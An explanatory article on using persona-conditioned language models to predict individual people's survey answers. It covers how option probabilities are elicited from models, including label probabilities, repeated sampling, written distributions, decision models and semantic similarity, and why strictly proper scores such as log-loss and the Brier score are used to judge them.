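# Predicting real people's survey answers with persona-conditioned language models, and how to score the predictions

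## What does it mean to predict a person's survey answer with a language model?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text before it. Since at least 2022, researchers have used these models to predict how people answer survey questions. They give the model a description of a real person, add a question with its answer options, and check which option the model assigns the highest probability. Companies sell the technique for market research and political polling, often under the name "silicon sampling", and sociologists use it to fill gaps in survey records. The technique can be used to predict one person's answer or the mix of answers in a whole population, and a model that predicts the mix well may still predict individual answers poorly.

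### Items, personas and prompts

An item is one survey question with a fixed list of answer options. Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, asked Americans in February 2026 how much they had heard or read about artificial intelligence. Of those who answered, 48 percent chose "A lot", 48 percent "A little" and 3 percent "Nothing at all". These options run from more to less, so this is an ordered item. The order matters because it makes some errors worse than others. If someone answered "A lot", predicting "A little" is a smaller error than predicting "Nothing at all". Many attitude questions use a Likert scale, whose options run in steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Other items have options with no order, such as a question about which candidate someone voted for.

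Real surveys also include answers that are hard to order. "Refused" has no place on a scale from "A great deal" to "Not at all", and it is hard to know where to put "Neither". Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, treated refusals separately and gave a "Neither" at the end of the list the average position of the other options. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, reduced every ordered item to two sides, so that "strongly agree" and "agree" both count as agreement. Their version of the task therefore tests whether a model can predict which side a person takes, but not how strongly.

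Researchers often test predictions on three surveys. The General Social Survey (GSS) began in 1972, according to NORC's *About the GSS*, and asks a nationally representative sample of US adults about topics from civil liberties to psychological well-being. The World Values Survey (WVS) has covered more than 120 countries in waves since 1981, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*. The American Trends Panel is Pew's standing panel of randomly selected US adults. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports 3,488 respondents in the June 2026 wave.

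A persona is the description of a person that researchers give to the model, usually taken from the respondent's own survey record. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) builds each persona from eight attributes in the US records of the World Values Survey: gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. If a record lacks one of these attributes, the persona omits it.

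A persona can also include opinions. In *German General Social Survey Personas*, Rupprecht, Fröhling and colleagues (2025) turned each of the 5,246 respondents to a German survey into a persona with basic demographics and up to 380 further attributes. One persona is a 58-year-old woman in a big city in eastern Germany who favours letting workers from outside the EU immigrate and is comfortable talking politics with friends and colleagues. They stored each persona both as a list of attributes and as prose that a language model wrote from the list. Two of the researchers checked 80 of these prose texts and found 69 accurate.

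Richer descriptions cost money to collect. Rupprecht and colleagues cite one project that paid 1,052 people up to $100 each for long interviews, and another that paid 2,058 people $37 each to answer 500 questions. Records like these are used to build a "digital twin", which *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) defines as a base language model combined with rich information about a particular person to mimic that person's behaviour.

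The prompt is the text that joins persona and item. Here is a short invented one:

> This person took part in a survey in the United States. She is 46, lives in a small town in Ohio, finished high school and works as a receptionist. She attends church about once a month and calls her political views moderate.
>
> How much do you trust your local newspaper to report the news accurately?
>
> 1. A great deal
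> 2. A fair amount
> 3. Not much
> 4. Not at all
>
> Which option did she choose? Reply with the number only.

There are other ways to put the persona in the prompt. To make a model answer as a Democrat would, Santurkar and colleagues tried an earlier multiple-choice question with the party already filled in, a free-text answer to a biographical question, and an instruction to pretend to be a Democrat. Taday Morocho and colleagues also ran every item with the persona deleted and the rest of the prompt unchanged, to isolate the persona's effect.

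### The task in symbols

Write i for a person and j for an item with options numbered 1 to K, where K can differ from item to item. The persona of person i is xᵢ. The model returns a forecast, which is one probability p(k | xᵢ, j) for each option k, and these probabilities add up to one:

p(1 | xᵢ, j) + p(2 | xᵢ, j) + … + p(K | xᵢ, j) = 1

Person i's actual answer is yᵢⱼ, a whole number from 1 to K. For the receptionist in the invented prompt, a model might return probabilities of 0.10, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.10. If she chose "Not much", then y = 3, and the model assigned a probability of 0.35 to her answer. Many studies collect only one option from the model, without probabilities. If that were the most likely option, "A fair amount", it would be scored as wrong, and the result would not show that "Not much" was a close second.

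The forecast depends on the person only through the persona. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes each GSS respondent by age, sex, race, highest degree, region, political views and party. Two respondents who match on all seven get the same forecast from the same prompt, even if one has great confidence in banks and the other hardly any. When their answers differ, a forecast that gives one answer all the probability is wrong for at least one of them. The best forecast gives each option a probability equal to the share of people with that persona who choose it, which is the main reason to ask for probabilities.

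For a fair test, the persona has to leave out the answer that the model is supposed to predict. Rupprecht and colleagues set aside 27 items as targets and kept them out of every persona. Each test case is one person paired with one item, and a model's score is an average over such pairs. The GSS data of Chen and colleagues contain 14,704 respondents and 10 items, which would make 147,040 pairs if every answer were recorded. There are only 85,898 pairs because many respondents have no recorded answer to some of the items.

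### Three uses for the same forecast

Some users want to predict the answer of one particular person. A model then succeeds by assigning a high probability to each person's actual answer yᵢⱼ, and errors in opposite directions do not cancel. Digital twins are an example of this use. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* mentions AI agents that might negotiate, work or even date on someone's behalf. An agent that misjudges its owner's preferences is of little use to that owner, even if many such agents match the public well on average.

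Others want to fill in answers that people did not give. Kim and Lee distinguish three versions of this problem, which differ in how much the model can learn from other answers to the same item.

| Task | The gap in the data | Answers to the item available for training |
|---|---|---|
| Imputation | Some respondents skipped or never received the item | Other respondents in the same year |
| Retrodiction | The survey left the item out in some years | Respondents in other years |
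| Unasked opinion prediction | The survey has never included the item | None |

Statistical methods for imputation existed long before language models. Retrodiction would let a historian trace support for same-sex marriage through years in which the GSS did not ask about it. In principle, a language model has the most to offer in predicting unasked opinions, because it can process the wording of a question that no respondent has seen. That task is also the hardest to do well. Kim and Lee report strong results for retrodiction and modest ones for unasked opinions. In real use there is no yᵢⱼ to check against, so they tested their models by hiding answers that the GSS did have and by comparing retrodicted opinion with other organisations' polls.

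The remaining use is to estimate how a population would answer. The simplest way is to make a forecast for each person in a representative sample and take a weighted average:

estimated share choosing option k = Σᵢ wᵢ p(k | xᵢ, j)

The weights wᵢ add up to one and correct for groups that are over- or underrepresented in the sample. Individual errors can cancel in the weighted sum. For example, if a population splits evenly on a yes-or-no item, a model that got every person wrong would still reproduce the 50–50 split.

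Errors that all point the same way do not cancel, and for this reason Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, argue for keeping a human survey in the calculation. They use prediction-powered inference, a method that needs a survey of n people and a much larger file, such as census data, with the same background variables but no answers. The model predicts answers for everyone in both. The estimate of the population's average answer is

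average prediction in the large file + average of (answer − prediction) among the people in the survey

Suppose the predictions average 2.9 on a four-point scale, but the people surveyed answered 0.2 lower on average than the model predicted for them, so the corrected estimate is 2.7. The survey corrects the model's bias, and the predictions reduce the noise because the survey only has to measure the part of the answers that the model misses. If the predictions account for a share R² of the variation in answers, a survey of n people becomes about as precise as one of n / (1 − R²) people. An R² of 0.10 is poor for predicting one person's answer, but it makes 1,000 interviews about as precise as 1,110. Across 83 outcomes from two US surveys, Wei and Zhu found gains of about 7 to 12 percent from conventional models trained on survey data and smaller gains from language models.

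### Where the idea came from

The phrase "silicon sampling" comes from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, a paper by political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University that appeared in a journal in 2023. They worked with GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. Their starting problem was that the internet users whose writing trains a language model are not a representative sample of voters. They treated the model as a joint distribution over votes V and personal backgrounds B,

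P(V, B) = P(V | B) P(B)

and assumed that its P(B) was wrong for any real electorate. So they took the backgrounds from the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of American voters, and relied on GPT-3 only for P(V | B). Each human respondent got one "silicon subject" with a first-person backstory, and together these made up a silicon sample.

In the voting study, the backstory listed up to ten facts about a respondent, including race, age, ideology, party and church attendance, and ended in an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". The forecast was the probability GPT-3 gave to each candidate's name. Averaged over the 2016 sample, GPT-3 gave Donald Trump a probability of 0.432, while the share of respondents who reported voting for him was 0.477. The candidate GPT-3 rated more likely matched the respondent's reported vote in 87 percent of cases, though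 the backstory already stated which party the respondent identified with.

In another study, closer to an ordinary questionnaire, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 eleven of a respondent's ANES answers as an interview and had it produce the twelfth. On average, the answers were nearly as strongly associated with one another as in the human data. They did not check whether the twelfth answer was right for each person. They called what they had measured "algorithmic fidelity", the degree to which a model mirrors the relationships between ideas, attitudes and backgrounds in human groups, and wrote that it does not imply an ability to simulate a specific individual. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) later went further, summarising the results as indicating that GPT-3 can be "a fairly calibrated predictor of an individual's answer", given that person's other answers.

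In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues instead asked whose opinions a model reproduces without a persona. They took 1,498 items from 15 American Trends Panel polls, recorded the probabilities that nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs assigned to the options, and compared them with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. On most topics, the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought it closer to that group, but only modestly. The study compared distributions of answers and did not predict how any individual would respond. The models in both papers are now several generations old, so these early results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

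### Who relies on the predictions

Market researchers have the clearest commercial motive for predicting survey answers. Chen and colleagues describe product teams that query synthetic personas to decide which features to build, and marketers who use them to test messages and estimate demand in different customer segments. A few calls to a model can replace a survey that would otherwise take months and cost thousands of dollars, and they take only minutes. According to FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), a policy statement by a poll aggregator, the survey company Qualtrics began letting clients combine synthetic and human panels in March 2026, a month after Simile raised $100 million to build systems that predict human behaviour. A marketer choosing between segments needs accurate predictions of the differences between groups, because a model that gets only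 the overall average right could lead them to advertise to the wrong people.

Polls aim to report the share of people who give each answer. Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, asked whether personas could stand in for respondents in polls before the 2026 US midterm elections, and Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, discussed simulated focus groups for political campaigns. Errors in simulated polls can reach the public as news. The Straits Times' *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling* (2026) describes how the news site Axios reported that a majority of people trusted their doctors and nurses, based on a simulation by the start-up Aaru with no human respondents. Axios later added a clarification.

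Members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) in June. The code reserves the word "respondents" for human beings, requires researchers to label AI-generated cases, and bars them from calling AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". Pew also tested synthetic surveys, and in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) answered "not really".

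Long-running social surveys can ask only so many questions before respondents tire, and the GSS has asked most of its items only once or twice. Kim and Lee suggest that survey designers could use predictions to decide what to ask, giving interview time to the questions that a model predicts badly. This plan depends heavily on knowing how accurate the predictions are, because if a survey skips a question one year, it can't collect that year's answers later.

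## How is a probability for each answer obtained from a model?

A forecast needs a probability for each answer option, but most language models produce text. Researchers have five main ways to get the probabilities. They can read them from the model's calculations, ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers, ask the model to write the probabilities out, use a newer kind of model that returns them directly, or let the model answer in free text and measure how close the text comes to each point on the scale. The same model with the same persona can give quite different forecasts under different methods, so an accuracy figure applies to the model and the method together.

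### Reading the probabilities of the option labels

Language models assign their probabilities to tokens, which are words or parts of words, by first computing a score for every token in their vocabulary. If the prompt ends with "Reply with the number only", the probabilities of "1", "2", "3" and "4" as the next token are already close to a forecast. They usually add up to less than one, because some probability goes to tokens that are not options. If q(k) is the probability of label k, the forecast is

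p(k) = q(k) / (q(1) + q(2) + … + q(K))

Suppose a model gives the four labels in the receptionist prompt probabilities of 0.08, 0.36, 0.28 and 0.08, which leaves 0.20 for other words such as "She". Dividing each by their total, 0.80, gives the forecast 0.10, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.10. Santurkar and colleagues used this method, which needs only one call to the model. When the options are words, several tokens can begin the same option. In *Survey Response Generation*, which compared eight methods on 32 million simulated answers, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) added up the probabilities of tokens such as "donald" and "Tru" to get the probability for Donald Trump.

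The label probabilities may be misleading if much of the probability at the first position falls on other tokens. For example, a chat model that usually opens with "My answer is" rarely starts its reply with a label. Earlier research that Ahnert and colleagues cite found that the most likely first token often doesn't match the answer the model then writes. One remedy is to start the reply with the model's usual opening words and read the label probabilities that come next. In Ahnert and colleagues' own tests, this predicted individuals significantly better on one of four surveys and slightly worse on another. Another limitation is that OpenAI's API returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so an unlikely option may have no reported probability.

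Even when a model returns valid answer labels, the probabilities tend to be too extreme. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, note that they concentrate on a few options, especially in models trained on human feedback. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, found that Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, put more than 0.999 on a single option in 88 percent of cases. It was good at identifying the most popular answer in a demographic group, but it gave almost no probability to the answers that other people in the group chose.

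### Asking many times and counting

Without access to the model's calculations, a researcher can send the same prompt n times and use the share of replies that chose each option as its forecast. These shares are noisy. An option the model chooses 5 percent of the time will be missing from 20 replies about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and the log-loss is infinite if the person chose that option. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, avoided zeros by giving 99 percent of the weight to the original forecast and 1 percent to an even spread across the options, so each option on a five-point item gets at least 0.002.

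Another weakness is that the counts depend on the researcher's choice of "temperature", T, a setting in most interfaces that controls how random the sampling is. When the answer is a single token, the model draws option k with a probability proportional to p(k)^(1/T). At a temperature of 1, the counts approach the label probabilities, but at 0.5 the receptionist forecast of 0.10, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.10 becomes roughly 0.03, 0.59, 0.36 and 0.03.

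More replies do not help if the model keeps giving the same answer. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 31 models answer a workplace survey 20 times as each of 30 Lithuanian employees, mostly at a temperature of 0.7. They measured the spread of answers by entropy, which is zero when one option has all the probability and 1.61 when five options are equally likely. The forecasts made by counting these replies had a median entropy of 0.32, about that of a 90–10 split between two options, while the real answers of other employees had an entropy of 1.36. The small number of replies explained only a small part of the forecasts' poor scores.

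A variant that takes less compute is to request all the draws in one reply. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes a prompt that requests 30 simulated answers as a string of digits, but warns that such a short string gives only a rough estimate. The draws are also not independent, because each digit the model generates depends on the ones before it.

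### Asking for the distribution in writing

The third method is to ask the model for the probabilities directly. Chen and colleagues gave the model a respondent's demographics and the item, asked for the probability that this respondent would choose each option, and required the reply in JSON, a standard format for structured data. This takes one call and works with any model that can follow the instruction. But the model generates the numbers as text, and nothing guarantees that they match how often it would choose each option. They also may not add up to one, in which case the researcher has to rescale them.

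Smaller models often fail to produce a readable reply. Llama-3.1-8B failed in 57 percent of cases on the General Social Survey and 85 percent on the World Values Survey, where many questions have ten answer options. Claude Haiku 4.5, another small model, failed in 40 percent of cases on the World Values Survey. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B never failed. Chen and colleagues capped replies at 100 tokens. Ten labelled probabilities take up most of that, so a model that added an explanation could have reached the limit before finishing.

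Many studies drop unreadable replies before computing a score, which biases the score if the failures are concentrated in harder cases. For example, a model that gets 60 percent of 60 easy predictions and 20 percent of 40 hard ones right has an accuracy of 44 percent. If 30 of the hard replies are unreadable and the researcher drops them, accuracy rises to 54 percent (38 out of 70), even though the model has become less useful. If the researcher counts them as wrong, accuracy falls to 38 percent.

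Chen and colleagues' data show a hint of this bias. Their non-AI comparison, which predicted the most common answer among people with similar demographics, was right in 38.8 percent of all World Values Survey cases but in 40.4 percent of those where Haiku's forecast was readable, so the readable cases were slightly easier. When they counted unreadable replies as wrong, Haiku's accuracy on that survey fell from 27 to 16 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the General Social Survey fell from 51 to 22 percent.

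Software can prevent some of these failures. *QSTN* (2025), a toolkit for giving questionnaires to language models, can restrict the model's vocabulary so that it can only give a valid reply, or use a second model to interpret unclear replies. If a reply is still unreadable, a researcher can substitute a fixed forecast, such as equal probabilities for all answers, and keep the case in the average.

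### Decision models

In September and October 2026, a new class of models became available that return probabilities and no text. Their providers call them decision models. A request has three parts: a "state", which for a survey is the persona; an instruction containing the item; and criteria, which are the points of the scale. In one of Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's requests, the persona was a 22-year-old woman in a non-managerial job at a small service company, and the item was "I can plan my work so that I finish it on time". A decision model named Jev returned

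never 0.01, rarely 0.15, sometimes 0.53, often 0.30, always 0.01

Most of these models can handle at least 64 items in one request. Running fourteen of the models on 100 personas and 68 items cost $1.27 in total.

Jev runs only on its developer's servers, so outsiders cannot inspect how it works. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, built open models of the same kind, which use the first method with extra training. These models keep only the scores of the valid option labels at the first answer token and turn them into probabilities. To train them, the researchers start with an ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, have it reason at length about a question, and then train it to give the resulting distribution immediately.

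Duan and colleagues also built JEVal, a benchmark of 11,257 questions from 36 datasets in fields such as law, medicine and mathematics. The table gives some of their results. To compute calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by the model's confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. A lower calibration error is better.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
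|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 78.4 | 0.053 |
| SII-Decision-27B (decision model made from Qwen3.8-27B) | 79.2 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning | 73.8 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning | 79.5 | 0.101 |
| GPT-6-Luna (OpenAI) without reasoning | 80.9 | 0.116 |

The comparison between Qwen3.8-27B and the decision model made from it is the most informative here, because the training kept the accuracy of long reasoning and removed most of the calibration error. However, it is weak evidence about surveys. Only 2.8 percent of JEVal's questions ask for a point on an ordered scale, and these accuracy and calibration figures exclude them. Most of the other questions have a correct answer, whereas a persona rarely determines what someone thinks. In separate controlled experiments, Duan and colleagues found that decision models often picked the most likely outcome but substantially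 overstated its probability. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that all fourteen models forecast real respondents' answers worse than the answer frequencies of other people did.

Decision models never return unreadable text, but they can still fail. One model, Solar Decide, had completed only 46 of 100 respondents after eight hours because of slow replies and server errors. Another, Microsoft-Decision-1, answered most negatively worded statements as if they were positive. Its average for "I usually resist new ideas" was 3.86 on a five-point scale, while real employees averaged 1.86. This error can't be detected from the format of the reply, so an item with a known answer is a useful check.

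### Mapping free text onto the scale

Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, took a different route. They work at PyMC Labs, a consultancy, and the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive, and they argue that models do badly on rating scales because researchers ask them for a number. Their method, semantic similarity rating, works as follows:

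1. The model receives a persona and a picture of a product idea, and writes a short reply to "How likely are you to purchase the product?"
2. A second model turns the reply into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The researchers do the same for five anchor statements, one per scale point, running from very unlikely to very likely to buy.
4. They compute the cosine similarity s(r) between the reply and each anchor r, which is higher when the two lists point in more similar directions.
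5. They subtract the lowest of the five similarities from all of them and rescale the results to add up to one.

In symbols, with s_min for the lowest similarity, the last step is

p(r) = (s(r) − s_min) / Σⱼ (s(j) − s_min)

If the similarities are 0.42, 0.45, 0.50, 0.58 and 0.55, subtracting the lowest and rescaling gives probabilities of 0, 0.075, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.325. Without the subtraction, the probabilities would range only from 0.17 to 0.23, because statements about buying something have similar embeddings whether they are positive or negative. The subtraction also gives one option a probability of exactly zero for each set of anchors. Maier and colleagues averaged over six sets, which leaves a zero only if the same scale point is least similar in all six. Their formula also allows a small added constant.

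They tested the method on 57 surveys of personal care products with 9,300 American participants. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o directly for a rating, it usually answered 3, while real people mostly chose 4 or 5. They measured similarity as one minus the largest gap between the cumulative answer shares of the simulated and the real participants. The score was 0.26 for direct ratings, 0.72 when GPT-4o converted its own free text into a rating, and 0.88 for the semantic similarity method. They also checked whether the products that people liked more scored higher in the simulation. With the semantic similarity method, the correlation between simulated and real results was 90 percent of the correlation between two random halves of the human sample, compared with about 80 percent for direct ratings.

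The 0.88 is less impressive than it looks because average purchase intent was close to 4.0 in every survey, so a method that always predicts mostly 4s and 5s will match the answers well whatever the product. Roughly this happened when Maier and colleagues removed the demographics from the prompts for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The predictions matched the human distribution very well (0.91), but the correlation across products fell from 92 to 50 percent of the attainable level. Maier and colleagues had also tuned the anchor statements by hand to the same 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on new ones. They did not test whether the method predicts individual people's answers.

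### Do the methods agree?

Lutz and colleagues gave each of their survey questions to OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, 100 times and compared the counted answers with the label probabilities. The average Wasserstein distance between the two was 0.034. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. For comparison, random answers were 0.25 away from the human distributions. Label probabilities were therefore a good approximation of this model's answers. Lutz and colleagues tested only this model, which had come closest to human answers, so the result may not hold for Llama-3.3-70B, whose forecasts are nearly certain.

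Meister and colleagues compared label probabilities, strings of simulated answers, and distributions that the model writes out. The written distributions came closest to human opinion. They call this a "knowledge-to-simulation gap" because a model can describe how a group's opinions are spread but does not reproduce that spread when it answers as a member of the group.

Ahnert and colleagues found much the same with ten open models on four surveys of Americans and Germans. Written distributions matched subgroups best overall, while forcing the model to name one valid option did well at predicting individuals. Label probabilities usually did worst at both, partly because they produced more unreadable results. Letting the models reason first did not consistently help. The differences came mainly from questions about vote choice, where methods that ask for a written reply scored 0.11 to 0.24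 higher than label probabilities on F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1. On the seven attitude items, the only ordered ones in the study, no method gained more than about 0.05.

Label probabilities can also improve a lot with correction. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) reports that, after recalibration with a regression, label probabilities gave the closest match to human answers in 10 of 24 settings. Written distributions are therefore the better default when there are no human answers to calibrate on. When there are, it makes sense to try both.

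### Option order, labels and the wording of the persona

Models' answers also depend on features of the prompt that should not matter. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* reports that every model tested was biased towards whichever option was labelled A, and that training to follow instructions did not reduce this bias. Asking the question with the options in every possible order, then averaging the probabilities by option instead of by letter, removes it. For base models, which have had no such training, the averaged answers were close to uniform, so most of what had looked like an opinion was an effect of the options' positions in the list. A four-option item has 24 possible orders and a five-option item has 120, so the computation needed for the full correction grows quickly.

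Newer models are steadier, but some of their answers still change when the options are reordered. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order, about 10 percent of single answers changed on the General Social Survey, for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. On the World Values Survey, 14 percent changed for Sonnet and 23 percent for Haiku. Rerunning the same General Social Survey prompt changed only 1 to 3 percent. Stability also depends on the method used to get the answer. Ahnert and colleagues varied both the order and the labels, and measured agreement between the answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For their larger models, agreement was 0.27 with label probabilities, 0.60 with written distributions and 0.74 when the model had to name one option.

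The wording of the persona has a similar effect. Rewriting a list of demographics as a sentence changed about 9 percent of answers in Chen and colleagues' tests. Lutz and colleagues compared nine wordings that told the model to be someone ("You are a Hispanic woman"), to think of someone, or to continue an interview in which the person had just stated their race and gender. The wordings conveyed race and gender in plain words, as labelled categories, or through a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia". The interview format brought answers closer to those of real Americans in four of five models, although the gain was modest. For OLMo-2-7B, the average distance fell from about 0.14 to 0.12.

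The wording had much larger effects on free text, which matters for any method that maps text onto a scale. OLMo-2-32B wrote almost all of its self-descriptions in a language other than English when the prompt said "Think of a Hispanic woman" or "man", but almost none when the prompt used surnames. With the interview format, some models more often dropped the role and replied as an AI assistant.

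### Turning a forecast back into one answer

Some analyses need a single answer per person, for example to fill a gap in a data file. Researchers commonly take the most probable option, round the forecast's mean to the nearest scale point, or draw an option at random using the forecast's probabilities. In Jev's forecast for the young employee, the most probable answer is "sometimes" (coded 3), and the mean of 3.15 also rounds to 3. A random draw gives "often" 30 percent of the time.

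If the probabilities are right, the most probable option is the best guess about one person. In this example it would be correct 53 percent of the time, while an option drawn at random from the probabilities would be correct 39 percent of the time (the sum of their squares). The rounded mean stays close to the truth on average, but it can be an answer that almost nobody gives. A forecast of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.40 for options 1 to 5 has a mean of 2.9, which rounds to option 3, whose probability is 0.05.

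Across a whole sample, the random draw has an important advantage. Similar personas get similar forecasts, so the other two rules give most people the same answer and the minority answers disappear. Random draws bring them back, but they weaken the links between items. Someone who likes their job will tend to say so on several related questions, whereas separate draws for each question are connected only through the persona. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured both effects on the same forecasts from Jev, where 1 means a perfect match to the human data:

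| How the answer is chosen | Match to answer shares | Match to correlations between items |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded mean | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Most probable option | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Random draw | 0.91 | 0.35 |

All fourteen decision models showed the same trade-off. The choice of rule also changed their overall similarity scores. Jev, for example, scored 0.681 with the rounded mean and 0.786 with the most probable option. An analyst who tries all three rules and reports the best result can make a model look better without changing its forecasts, so Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend choosing the rule before scoring.

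## What do log-loss and the Brier score reward?

A scoring rule turns a forecast and the person's actual answer into one number. Log-loss and the Brier score are the best-known rules for probabilities over a list of options. With both, lower is better, and a forecast gets the best expected score when it matches the true probabilities. They differ mostly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes.

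### Why accuracy is not enough

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the forecast's most probable option was the person's answer. It ignores every other probability in the forecast. Suppose many people share a persona, and 5, 10, 20, 40 and 25 percent of them choose options 1 to 5 on some item. Forecast A is (0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.25), which matches these shares exactly. Forecast B is (0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.95, 0.01). Both give option 4 the highest probability, so both are right 40 percent of the time, even though B gives that option a probability of 0.95.

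Averaging the probability that the forecast gave to each person's actual answer makes this problem worse. On this measure, the wrong forecast, B, scores higher than the right one, A (0.388 against 0.275). A forecast that puts all its probability on option 4 gets the highest possible score, 0.40.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, set out the standard way to rule out such scores. Write p(k) for the forecast's probability of option k, t(k) for the true probability, and S(p, k) for the score when the answer is k. The expected score of forecast p is

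S(p, t) = Σₖ t(k) S(p, k)

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast can beat the true distribution on average. When lower scores are better, this means S(t, t) ≤ S(p, t) for every forecast p and every true distribution t, where S(p, t) is the expected score of p when answers follow t. The rule is strictly proper if the two scores are equal only when p = t. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because B ties with the true distribution. The average probability given to the actual answer is not proper.

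The idea comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that forecasters would report something other than what they believed to do well on the official score. A researcher who tunes a language model to answer survey questions creates the same problem, even though the model has no motive to misreport. If the researcher tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the best score, an improper score will steer them towards overconfident forecasts. In *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Du (2020) makes this point about choosing a model's parameters, where no human forecaster is involved.

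### Why the two scores are strictly proper

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. If the person's answer is y, the log-loss is −ln p(y). Its expected value splits into two sums:

−Σₖ t(k) ln p(k) = −Σₖ t(k) ln t(k) + Σₖ t(k) ln [t(k) / p(k)]

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the true distribution, which no forecast can change. The other is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the forecast. To prove that it is never negative, use the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Summing over the options that people do choose,

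Σₖ t(k) ln [p(k) / t(k)] ≤ Σₖ t(k) [p(k) / t(k) − 1] = Σₖ p(k) − Σₖ t(k) ≤ 0

The left side is the negative of the divergence, so the divergence is at least zero, and it equals zero only if p(k) = t(k) for every option. Log-loss is therefore strictly proper.

The Brier score is the sum of squared gaps between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Multiplying out the squares gives Σₖ p(k)² − 2p(y) + 1. Its expected value is

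Σₖ p(k)² − 2 Σₖ t(k) p(k) + 1 = Σₖ [p(k) − t(k)]² + 1 − Σₖ t(k)²

The expected Brier score also has a part that the forecaster cannot change, the constant 1 − Σₖ t(k)². This is the chance that two people picked at random from the group give different answers. The rest is the squared distance between the forecast and the truth, which is zero only when they are the same. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) calls the constant Gini impurity and notes that it plays the same role for the Brier score as entropy does for log-loss.

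Now take one person from the group, who answers 4. Forecast A has a log-loss of −ln 0.40 = 0.916 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Its Brier score is

0.05² + 0.10² + 0.20² + (0.40 − 1)² + 0.25² = 0.475

The table compares A with other forecasts, both for this person and on average over everyone with the persona.

| Forecast | Log-loss if the answer is 4 | Brier score if the answer is 4 | Average log-loss | Average Brier score |
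|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the true shares) | 0.916 | 0.475 | 1.415 | 0.725 |
| Uniform (0.20 each) | 1.609 | 0.80 | 1.609 | 0.80 |
| B (0.95 on option 4) | 0.051 | 0.003 | 2.645 | 1.127 |
| Certain of option 2 | infinite | 2 | infinite | 1.80 |

Forecast B does best for this person by a wide margin, but over the whole group it does worse than the uniform forecast, which contains no information about anyone. One person's score is largely luck, so only averages over many people are worth comparing. Even the perfect forecast has an average log-loss of 1.415 and an average Brier score of 0.725 here, because people who share a persona give different answers.

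Average log-loss is easy to convert to a probability. Raising e to the power of minus the average log-loss gives the typical (geometric mean) probability that the forecast assigned to the answers people gave. This is 0.24 for A and 0.07 for B. The Brier score can't be interpreted as directly, which is one of Du's arguments for always reporting log-loss.

### Where the two scores disagree

For a single answer, log-loss depends only on the probability of the option the person chose. Statisticians call this locality. The Brier score also depends on how the forecast spreads the remaining probability. Suppose the answer is 4 on a five-point scale and a forecast gives it 0.40. The log-loss is 0.916 however the forecast spreads the other 0.60, but the Brier score is 0.45 if it spreads that evenly over the other four options and 0.72 if it puts it all on one of them.

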